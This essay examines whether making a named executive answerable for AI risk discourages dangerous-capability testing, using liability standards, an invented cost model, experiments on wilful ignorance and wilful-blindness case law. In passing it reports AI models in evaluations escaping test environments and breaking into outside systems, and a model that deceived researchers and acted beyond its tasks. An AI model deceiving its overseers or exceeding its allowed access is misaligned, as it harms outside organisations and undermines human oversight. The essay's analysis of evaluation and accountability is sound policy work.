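# Named accountable executives and the incentive not to learn about AI risks

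## What it means to make one executive answerable for AI risk

An accountable executive is a named senior person who must answer for how an organisation manages a defined risk, whether or not that person does the work. Banks in the United Kingdom have had to name such people since 2016, and Noon (2026), in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, calls giving AI risk an owner "common advice by now". After several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that models under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations, commentators proposed going further and punishing the people in charge as well as the firms. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, argued that those who manage AI companies should face prosecution and jail if they let their models run wild.

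Suppose a company plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its evaluation team tells the safety officer that it could test before then whether the model can break into a corporate network without human help. If she agrees and the model succeeds, she has to either argue for a delay that the rest of the company does not want or approve the release of a model she knows is dangerous. If she declines, the launch goes ahead on schedule and nobody at the company knows whether the model can do this. Does being personally answerable for the risk make her more or less likely to agree to the test?

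Companies do face choices of roughly this kind. OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. In internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive the company's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to press reports that Gangwar (2026) summarises in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. If nobody had run those tests, the company would have had no finding to act on and would quite possibly have launched the model in October.

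### Responsible, accountable and liable

The words "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" overlap in everyday English, but they describe different positions. The engineer who builds and runs a safety test is responsible for it because she does the work. The safety officer is accountable, which means that she has to explain and defend how the company handled the risk, whether to the board, a regulator or the public. She still has to answer for the testing if she delegates it to someone else. A person or company is liable if the law can impose a penalty on them, such as damages, a fine, a ban from the industry or a prison sentence.

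An executive can be accountable for AI risk without being legally liable for it. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House commitment to internal controls, independent audits and review by a board-level committee. The government announced no means of enforcing it, and President Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An executive at one of these companies may have to answer to the committee, but the commitment itself carries no legal penalty for her.

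Where the law does impose penalties, they usually fall on the company. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026) note in *Corporate Governance 2026* that officers and directors in the United States are not normally personally liable for their company's violations unless they were directly involved. Even the company's own liability for AI is uncertain. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for the damage when an AI system acts on its own, or on how careful a developer has to be. So giving an executive the title of AI risk owner does not by itself expose her to much personal liability. A legislature or regulator has to add the penalty and decide what it is for.

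### Four grounds for blame

One option is to punish executives who act despite actual knowledge, meaning awareness of the fact itself. The safety officer has actual knowledge if she has read a result showing that the model can break into networks, and she acts despite it if she then signs the release. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026), who founded a hair-supplement company and now invests in AI developers including Anthropic and xAI, calls for personal consequences for leaders like her, who know that their systems pose serious risks and ship them anyway. He also wants consequences for leaders who underfund their safety teams, which is a different kind of fault because a leader can do that without knowing of any particular danger.

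Recklessness requires less. Roughly, a reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good justification. The officer would be reckless if she had watched the previous model come close to breaking in, thought the new one could probably succeed, and approved the launch without checking. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in April 2026, would limit lawsuits against AI developers over disasters such as those causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To get that protection, a developer would have to show, among other things, that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was merely careless could apparently still qualify for the protection.

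To decide whether an officer was negligent, a court asks what a reasonable person in the same position would have done. If that person would have run the test, ignorance is no excuse. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposes a criminal offence based on this idea. Suppose a company's AI agents escape a test environment and damage a hospital's systems. The prosecution would have to prove that the company developed and deployed the system and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe's offence applies to companies, but he also mentions Australian workplace-manslaughter laws under which an officer whose negligence causes a death risks up to 25 years in prison.

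Finally, a legislature can impose strict liability, under which the injured party need only show that the defendant's activity caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The institute justifies the bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) by arguing that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. This bill, too, would make the developer liable. Strict liability for individuals is rarer, although Slabe cites two US Supreme Court decisions,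 from 1943 and 1975, that upheld the convictions of senior officers without requiring proof that they knew of the violation.

Knowledge and recklessness depend on what was in the officer's mind in a way that negligence and strict liability do not. Courts can narrow this difference through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which lets them treat someone who suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it as if they knew it. Still, an officer deciding whether to run a test might care a good deal about which of the four standards applies to her.

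### What there is to know about a model

The test in the officer's case is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic describes a common design in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that secret information, the "flag", is on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. The testers run the model without the safeguards that protect the released product, to measure what the underlying model can do.

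Developers run these tests before release because they do not yet know what the model can do, and nobody can reliably predict this from how it was trained. An officer who declines a test is therefore in a different position from a manager who hides a damaging report, because there is no report to hide. The danger may still be real, but there is no evidence of it until someone decides to run the test.

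Computers write incident logs automatically, but the logs can go unread. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had known that the test machines had a live internet connection, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

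Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that that search was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, the company found a batch it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious. The record of the January break-in had therefore existed for about seven months before anyone at the company knew what it contained. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone was avoiding the logs. The company had no particular reason to look until a competitor's disclosure, and it found the fourth case only because it was preparing to show the files to an outsider.

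Staff warnings are a third source. Someone already knows of a risk, or at least suspects it, but the officer will hear of it only if staff escalate the warning, which means passing it up the organisation to someone with the power to act on it, and if the person at the top listens. According to Duball, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored security concerns that its staff raised months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

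The difference also affects what evidence a court can later examine. A court can read logs that the company never read and hear from an engineer whose warning was not acted on, but if nobody ran a test, the only evidence will be, at most, an email offering to run it.

### The accountability firewall

Even with all the evidence, an outsider may struggle to say whose fault a failure was. The best-known description of this problem comes from British banking. In 2012, after traders had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, the UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of members of both Houses. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the commission's report, concluded that senior bankers had enjoyed an "accountability firewall" between themselves and the misconduct below them.

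The firewall rested on two excuses. The more common one was ignorance, which the Commission thought was "not always accidental". It said executives understood that nobody would punish them for what they could not see, and so they "promptly donned the blindfolds". Executives who plainly had known could instead say that everyone had taken part in the decision, so no individual was to blame. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects committed the crime together. The Commission was a group of politicians judging other people's motives after a scandal, and it hedged a little, writing of a "perhaps deliberately poor" understanding of the front line. But it had taken a great deal of evidence, and the pattern seems plausible.

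Many banks used a system of "three lines of defence", which divides the control of risk between front-line staff, risk and compliance officers, and internal auditors. The Commission thought this made it unclear who was responsible for what and weakened accountability, and that the officers who were supposed to challenge front-line staff lacked the standing to do so. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn added in 2015 that committee decisions and matrix structures, in which one employee reports to several managers, had made it hard for regulators to identify who was responsible for a breach.

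As a remedy, the Commission proposed assigning every key responsibility in a bank to a specific senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or putting the decision to a committee. The financial regulator, the FCA (2013), agreed that a named individual should be accountable for each key risk.

The division of work in an AI company could easily create a firewall between its executives and responsibility for failures. One team trains the model, another tests it, a contractor may build the test environment, and a product team wants to release it. Anthropic attributed its open internet connection to a misunderstanding with its contractor and said that many factors had contributed. It took responsibility for fixing the problems as if it alone were at fault, in keeping with what it called a "blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, investigators look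 for causes rather than culprits, so that staff have no reason to hide their mistakes. People who work this way may well see naming one answerable executive as a step backwards.

### Two predictions

Those who favour naming an executive expect her to demand bad news early. She will have to answer for a disaster in any case, so she would rather hear about a problem three weeks before launch, when she can still fix the model or hold it back. She also can't assume that another department has run the test, because she knows she is responsible for the risk. Tsetis says personal liability affected him this way. He had a checklist of what to test, but being liable made him worry about what was missing from it, and he made sure that problems reached him before his managers could play them down. He is one founder recalling a supplement business, and he holds shares in the industry he is writing about.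 But the reasoning does not depend on his example, and the Commission hoped for much the same when it wrote that executives should have "an incentive to know what is happening on their watch".

The opposing prediction is that she will prefer not to know. As long as she has no result, she can approve the launch in good faith. Once she has a bad one, she must either fight her colleagues over a delay or go ahead with a document on file showing that she knew. She could turn the test down without meaning any harm. She might object that three weeks is tight, the method is new, or a false alarm would be expensive, and any of these may be true. Her staff will notice which findings she doesn't welcome and may stop bringing them to her. A witness named Crowley gave a version of this warning to a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, in 2019, when Ireland was considering individual accountability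 for bankers. He said in his written statement that the focus on accountability could produce "a culture of protection rather than of improvement", in which people avoid decisions so that they don't have to answer for them. A senator on the committee called this approach very disappointing. Admittedly, an industry that did not want the rule could be expected to give the same warning.

Supporters and sceptics of naming an executive can both cite the blindfolded bankers as evidence. Supporters argue that the bankers could safely avoid looking because no particular risk belonged to any of them, and that assigning the risks would have removed that safety. Sceptics emphasise the part of the Commission's sentence about executives who would not be punished for what they could not see. If the law names an officer but punishes her only for what she knew, she has more reason than the bankers had to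 avoid learning about risks.

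## When an officer gains by not looking

Whether the officer runs the test depends on what she expects to lose if she does and if she doesn't. A small economic model can show when her choice changes. It assumes that she weights each possible loss by its probability and picks the option with the smallest expected loss. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
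|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI model has a serious failure | 0.2 |
| c | Cost to the officer of a test that reveals any such failure | 1 |
| F | Cost to her of fixing it (delay, lost bonus, conflict) | 5 |
| h | Chance that an unfixed failure leads to harm that someone traces to her | 0.1 |
| K | Her penalty if she knew of the failure | 200 |
| U | Her penalty if she did not know | varies |

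If a disaster takes an officer by surprise, her losses include her job and the value of her shares. A law that punishes only actual knowledge adds nothing to those losses. Strict liability makes them as large as they would be if she had known of the risk. Under a negligence standard, how much she loses depends on whether a court thinks a reasonable officer would have run the test that could have revealed the risk.

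### Three zones

Suppose she runs the test, which costs her 1. One time in five it reveals a failure, which she can fix for 5. Releasing the AI model without the fix carries a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 200, an expected cost of 20, so she fixes the failure. Her expected cost from testing is therefore c + pF = 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.

If she doesn't test, she loses U only if there is a failure, it does harm and someone traces the harm to her. Her expected loss is phU = 0.2 × 0.1 × U = 0.02U.

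She might also get the answer for nothing, for example because an engineer has already run the test and offers her the report. Reading it saves her the 1 but still leaves her with a one-in-five chance of having to pay 5 for a fix, so it costs her pF = 1. Her three options compare as follows:

| Penalty if she did not know (U) | Cost of staying ignorant | Cost of reading a free report | Cost of running the test |
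|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 80 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 150 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

When U is below 50, she would rather not hear the answer even if it is free. This threshold is F/h, where the expected penalty for an unfixed failure equals the cost of fixing it. Between 50 and 100 she accepts free reports but will not pay for a test, and above 100 she pays for one. The second threshold is higher than the first by c/(ph), which is also 50 with these numbers, because the expected penalty now has to cover the cost of the test as well as the fix.

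An officer in the middle zone could look quite conscientious, because she reads her staff's reports, acts on them, and has no reason to discourage them. But she will not pay for tests, and evidence of a dangerous capability often does not exist until somebody tests for it. An officer in the lowest zone also has a reason to stop the reports.

The first threshold does not depend on p, so an officer in the lowest zone prefers not to find out however strongly she suspects a failure, and a stronger suspicion makes her less willing to look. With U = 20, she loses 5 from a failure if she learns of it and has to fix it, and an expected 2 if she doesn't. Ignorance therefore leaves her 0.6 better off on average when she thinks there is a 20% chance of a failure, and 2.7 better off when she is 90% sure. This is strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to obtain information because having it would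 leave you worse off, and it most benefits the people with the most reason to worry.

### Raising the penalty for knowing

Raising K gives the officer no more reason to test, though a legislature that wants more testing may be tempted to do it because few people would defend an executive who knowingly released a dangerous AI model. If K rises from 200 to 2,000, the test still costs her 2, because she was already going to fix any failure she found. Staying ignorant still costs her 0.02U, so the three zones don't move.

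K does have an effect at lower levels. If K were under 50, she would release an AI model with a known failure, because the expected penalty would be less than the 5 she would spend on a fix. So a penalty for knowing gets known failures fixed, but gives her no reason to discover more.

Real fixes sometimes fail, and a higher K then discourages testing. Suppose one fix in five fails, and a court would hold that she knew about the remaining failure. With K at 200, the leftover risk costs her 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = 4 each time she finds a failure, which raises the total cost of testing from 2 to 2.8. With K at 2,000, the leftover risk costs 40 and the total rises to 10. She would then test only if U were above 500, compared with 140 when K was 200.

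She wants to avoid a free report because of the gap between the penalties K and U. If they were equal, the report could not leave her worse off, because she could ignore it.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why supporters and sceptics of naming an executive could both cite the blindfolded bankers. The accountability firewall kept h low. Suppose it was 0.01. A banker who knew of a failure would then have expected a penalty of only 0.01 × 200 = 2, and would not have spent 5 on fixing it. Naming one person raises h, say to 0.1, so she now fixes the failures she knows about. If U is also 200, she pays 2 for the test as well, because the expected penalty for staying ignorant has risen from 0.4 to 4. If U is zero, however, naming her only makes her more reluctant to look. Reading a free report used to cost her 0.4, because she could ignore a reported failure at little risk, and now costs her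 1.

### Punishing the missing test

A regulator could instead impose a duty to find out, which is a legal obligation to look for a risk. An officer who doesn't look breaks this duty even if she knew nothing. Call the penalty for a missing test A, and the probability that an audit catches it a. Her expected penalty for staying ignorant is now 0.02U + aA. Even with U at zero, she tests once aA exceeds 2. If auditors catch half of all missing tests, a penalty of just over 4 is enough. Without A, U would have to exceed 100 to have the same effect, because U applies only after a failure has done harm and someone has traced it to her, while an auditor can find a missing test at any time.

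Unfortunately, she can put a weak test in the file. Her team might give the AI model only a handful of attempts, or leave on the safeguards that a proper evaluation would turn off. Suppose such a test costs 0.2 and catches one failure in ten. With U at zero, her total cost is 0.3, and if the auditor accepts the test, she will choose it over the real one however large A becomes. She would prefer the real test only if U were above about 94, which is almost as high as the threshold without any audit. A clean result may also reduce U by making her look careful in court. To prevent this, the auditor has to judge whether the test could have found the failure, and experts may disagree about that when the AI model is new.

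Raising U has its own limit, because nobody can pay more than she has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) covers it. If the most any court could take from the officer is worth 60 to her, she will read free reports but not pay for a test, whatever damages the statute sets. Prison isn't limited by her wealth, but it has a maximum too, and a life sentence is the same penalty whether a disaster has a hundred victims or a million.

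The limit on what the officer can lose matters most for catastrophes, which are unlikely as well as enormous. If h is one in a thousand and she can lose at most 60, an unfixed failure costs her an expected 0.06, so she would not spend 5 to fix it even if she knew about it. Small, frequent penalties for missing tests would not exceed what she can pay and can still get the test done, but the regulator would also need a way to make her act on the result.

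### Shavell and Arlen on the incentive to look

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the general problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). He found that strict liability leads people who might injure others to acquire as much information about the risk as society would want. They pay for the harm whether or not they knew of the danger, so the information is worth as much to them as to society. For the officer, strict liability means setting both K and U equal to the full harm.

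Testing is not always best for society. If an accident would cost its victims 60, an untested release causes an expected harm of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it costs to test and fix. An officer who skipped that test would not be avoiding anything she ought to know. The comparison is rough, because some of the 2 may be her lost bonus, which is hardly a cost to society. The result also assumes that injurers can pay in full and that courts can trace the harm to them. Neither is very likely when one executive is held liable for a catastrophe.

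In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, identified a problem that remains even when the penalty does not depend on knowledge. When a company is criminally liable for its employees' crimes, monitoring them deters some crimes but also uncovers others, and prosecutors can use what the company finds against it. If monitoring adds more liability than it prevents, the company does better by monitoring less.

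An AI company deciding whether to search its old logs may face a similar choice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the logs contain an unnoticed incident, and that the penalty is 200 whether or not the company knew. Without a search, outsiders would trace the incident to the company one time in ten. A search would create a record that is certain to come out, raising the expected penalty from 4 to 40. Setting U equal to K therefore does not remove the incentive to leave logs unread. Unlike a test before release, the search cannot prevent the harm, which has already happened, although it may help prevent the next one. Anthropic searched its logs and published what it found, so companies do not always give in to the incentive not to look.

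Hamdani and Klement reached a related conclusion about professional firms such as the accountants Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction. They showed that the threat of ruin might discourage such firms from monitoring for misconduct. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability with rules that reduce a company's liability if it runs a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing. Arlen nonetheless strongly favours keeping corporate criminal liability, and also favours prosecuting the officers responsible, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

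### Experiments on choosing not to know

All of this shows that people can gain by avoiding information. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on whether they actually do avoid it. Each participant chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In the baseline version, participants knew that A would leave another person with $1 and that B would give that person $5, and 74% gave up a dollar to choose B.

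In the second version, the other person's payoffs were hidden. They were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, in which case A was better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% chose B, half the share in the baseline, and everyone who had stayed ignorant took the $6. The researchers concluded that many participants in the baseline had been fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair to others or to themselves.

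However, some people may have skipped the click just to save effort. To check, Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, replaced the button with two paper folders, one labelled to reveal the payoffs and one labelled not to. Opening either took the same effort, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The results were much the same. With open payoffs, 78% made the fair choice. With hidden payoffs and conflicting interests, 22% did, while 53% chose to stay ignorant. The experiment had only 54 students, half of whom made the decisions.

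The pattern has held up in much larger samples. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 of the studies and found that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant. Inattention and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizeable part of this, so some participants were probably not avoiding anything.

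No law punished these participants for what they knew or did not know, so the legal parts of K and U were both zero. The information was also free, yet people still avoided it. The most likely explanation is that taking the $6 feels worse when you know that it costs someone else $4. Conscience therefore makes the total penalty for knowing higher than the penalty for not knowing. This gap would remain even if a legislature made the legal penalties equal.

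Grossman and Hua report that people in the laboratory avoid information more when it costs more to get and when they are under time pressure. The default matters too. In one experiment, ignorance was most common when participants would stay uninformed unless they acted, less common when they had to choose one way or the other, and least common when they would see the information unless they declined it. An officer three weeks from a launch, with an expensive test that will not happen unless she approves it, faces all three conditions that favor ignorance.

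The 40% is still not an estimate for executives, because the typical participant was a student making an anonymous decision about a stranger and a few dollars. The officer is paid to look for risks, her colleagues can see what she decides, and she may have to explain a refusal to look years later. Such scrutiny could make her more willing to look, but the evidence is mixed. In some experiments that Grossman and Hua describe, the presence of third parties who might inform or punish changed how often people stayed ignorant. In others, people kept trying to avoid information despite an informer, and in one, ignorance still protected people from blame. The experiments make it unlikely that only unusually cynical people avoid bad news, but they don't measure how often safety officers do.

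### Answering for the process or the outcome

The penalties U and A also differ in a way that psychologists have studied. U makes the officer answer for an outcome, the harm, while A makes her answer for her process, meaning how she made the decision. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability improves people's judgment, when it has no effect and when it worsens their biases. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) later reported that the behavioural research finds "few positive effects for outcome-based accountability".

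Process accountability, which requires people to justify how they decided, worked better. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists experiments in which people held to it were less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action, judged probabilities more accurately and searched more thoroughly for information. One explanation is that answering for results creates stress, which makes thinking more rigid, whereas people who answer for their methods know they are safe as long as they can defend them. An officer with that assurance has less to fear from a bad test result, since finding it is part of doing her job properly.

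But Patil and colleagues doubt that the advantage carries over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think carefully about what they could defend to anyone. In a company with an approved procedure, people can simply follow it, even if it is a bad one like the officer's weak test. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that process rules can become "Potemkin-village facades", put up to deflect awkward questions from outsiders. They also give an example of people gaming outcome measures. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year, the managers changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company as a whole.

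The effect of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found in three studies that process accountability consistently improved judgment on relatively simple tasks but had no such advantage on more complex ones. Deciding whether an AI model is safe to release is surely closer to the more complex tasks.

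Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran one for ten months in a forecasting tournament. More than a thousand participants answered up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be accountable for their accuracy, for their use of recommended methods, for both or for neither. The accuracy group forecast better than the method group, and the gap grew over time. The method group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Those accountable for both forecast better than the method group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

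This is a serious challenge to the earlier preference for process, but the forecasters differ from the officer. They repeatedly found out whether they had been right, and they could not improve their scores by avoiding information. In the invented example here, only 2% of untested releases end in harm that anyone traces to the officer. She could skip the test for years, see nothing go wrong and conclude that her judgment was sound. She would learn very little from penalties for outcomes until a disaster happened, so the case for examining her process is stronger than it was for the forecasters. Banking regulators consider both outcomes and process to some extent, by asking after a breach whether the manager had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent it.

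Experiments with working professionals are less common. In one, *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies joined a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than rely on the most accurate information. Philip Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that "only quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people think more self-critically. If an officer answers to a chief executive who wants to launch on time, making the officer more accountable might only make her better at finding reasons to launch.

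## When the law treats chosen ignorance as knowledge

An officer has a reason to avoid a test when her penalty for ignorance (U) is low enough compared with her penalty for knowledge (K). Courts can close part of that gap through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which imposes K on an officer who deliberately avoided confirming a suspicion, even though she never saw a result. How many officers this covers depends on how strong and specific the suspicion has to be, and on what counts as avoiding confirmation.

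### Innkeepers and smugglers

The doctrine grew out of English criminal cases. In *R v Sleep* (1861), a jury convicted a man of possessing copper that bore the government's mark. The judges overturned the conviction because the jury had found neither that he knew about the mark nor that he had wilfully shut his eyes to it, which implied that shutting his eyes would have been enough. The classic illustration is an innkeeper who believes guests are gambling in his back room and takes care never to go in.

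The US Supreme Court reviewed this history in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces. In one of its earliest American examples, from 1882, a federal trial judge told jurors that nobody may "close his eyes, when he pleases, upon all sources of information" and then offer his ignorance as an excuse.

The leading modern case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat. Jewell testified that he had not known about the drugs, but evidence suggested he knew of the compartment and had avoided checking it so he could deny responsibility if stopped. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him if he was ignorant only because of "a conscious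 purpose to avoid learning the truth".

Nine of the thirteen appeal judges upheld the conviction. They reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people commonly say they "know" things they are less than certain of. Many couriers can truthfully say they never looked, and the judges worried that if this were a defence, drug traffickers "would make the most of it".

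The majority relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes. Under that section, a person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it does not. The section does not require her to have avoided finding out. An officer who thought it highly probable that her AI model could break into networks, and released it anyway, would have known of the danger under this definition even if nobody had offered her a test.

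Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, dissented with three colleagues because the jury instruction had left out both halves of the definition. Choosing not to know is blameworthy only in someone who already has a good idea of what they would find. Kennedy gave the example of a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. Even if the child decides to take it home without finding out what is inside, he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs.

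The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now covers both of Kennedy's points. To treat a defendant as knowing a fact, jurors must find that she was aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not treat her as knowing it if she sincerely believed the opposite or was merely careless or foolish.

### The copied deep fryer

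*Global-Tech* was a patent case about a deep fryer with an outer surface that stayed cool, which the French company SEB had invented and patented in the US. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design. Sunbeam sold Pentalpha's fryers for less than SEB's.

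SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The justices held that this claim required knowledge, but that wilful blindness would satisfy that requirement. Under their test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The justices thought this test was too loose because it required neither a high probability nor an active effort to stay ignorant. They wanted to keep wilful blindness distinct from recklessness and negligence, which are easier to prove.

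Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. Its chief executive, John Sham, held US patents himself and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack American patent markings. The justices found it "even more telling" that he had not told the lawyer about the copying. They could see no motive except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". When asked whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham replied only that a patent search is not an easy job.

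Suppose an officer of an AI company hires an outside firm to evaluate a model but withholds transcripts showing that the model nearly broke out of its test environment. If the firm finds nothing, its report may look like evidence of care. But if a court learns about the transcripts, the report could become evidence against the officer, just as the lawyer's letter was used against Pentalpha.

### Nelson's telescope and the Canadian test

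Canadian courts look closely at why a person didn't ask. In the Supreme Court of Canada case *R. v. Sansregret* (1985), a man broke into his former partner's home and threatened her until she pretended to consent to sex. He knew that she had complained of rape, and a few weeks later he did it again. The trial judge thought he had honestly believed in her consent, but the Supreme Court held him guilty because he had blinded himself to the truth. Alexi's *recklessness and wilful blindness* quotes the Court's definition, which covers a person who sees the need to inquire but declines to "because he does not wish to know the truth".

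Sansregret was convicted despite his honest belief, whereas under the Model Penal Code a sincere belief that the fact does not exist rules out knowledge. The difference could matter to an officer who has persuaded herself that her model is safe. In Canada she might not be able to rely on that belief if she had kept it only by refusing to check.

Canadian prosecutors do have to show a motive for not finding out. In a case about whether a woman knew what was in a plastic tote bin, the Yukon Courts (2026) repeated the rule that the defendant must have avoided final confirmation because she wanted to be able to deny knowledge. The prosecution can prove this from the surrounding circumstances, which sometimes include the defendant's own words. Briscoe, for example, drove a group of people to the place where some of them murdered a girl, and told them that he did not want to see anything. The Supreme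 Court ordered a new trial so that a court could consider wilful blindness, as TheCourt.ca's *Prosecutorial Pragmatism in R. v. Briscoe* recounts.

The leading English authority is an insurance case, the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). In May 1990 an engineer's torch started a fire on the Star Sea. The master did not know how to use the carbon dioxide system properly and took about two and a half hours to decide to use it. Defective dampers in the funnel made matters worse, and the fire destroyed the ship. Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906 the insurers did not have to pay if the owners had knowingly sent an unseaworthy ship to sea. Fires had already broken out on two other ships in the fleet, and the insurers argued that the managers' response to them showed that they had turned a blind eye, according to Casemine's *Manifest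 Shipping Company Limited v. Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Limited and Others*.

In *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others*, Lord Scott compared blind-eye knowledge to Nelson at the battle of Copenhagen, who put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing what he knew he would see with the good one. Lord Scott required both a suspicion that certain facts may exist and a decision not to take any step to confirm them. The owners won because nobody whose state of mind counted as theirs had suspected that this master was incompetent in the relevant way or that these dampers were defective.

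The American test requires deliberate action, while Lord Scott's test and the Canadian test can be met by doing nothing. Suppose an engineer emails the safety officer that the model will probably pass a break-in test, asks permission to run the test, and gets no reply. An English or Canadian court could treat the officer's silence as a decision not to inquire. An American court might look for something she did to avoid the answer.

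### Is avoiding knowledge as bad as having it?

Kennedy had joined the Supreme Court by the time of *Global-Tech* and was the only justice to dissent. "Willful blindness is not knowledge", he wrote, and he doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy. He thought it was not obvious, for example, whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying in the witness box is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie, and that elected legislators should decide.

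Douglas Husak and Craig Callender's 1994 article on wilful ignorance and the "equal culpability" thesis examines the principle of legality, the rule that the state may punish people only for what the law has already forbidden. If the legislature wrote "knowingly" and the defendant did not know, the argument goes, a judge who convicts her because she was just as bad as someone who knew has in effect written a new offence. This argument applies however wicked she was. Husak and Callender also doubted that wilfully ignorant people are always as blameworthy as those who know.

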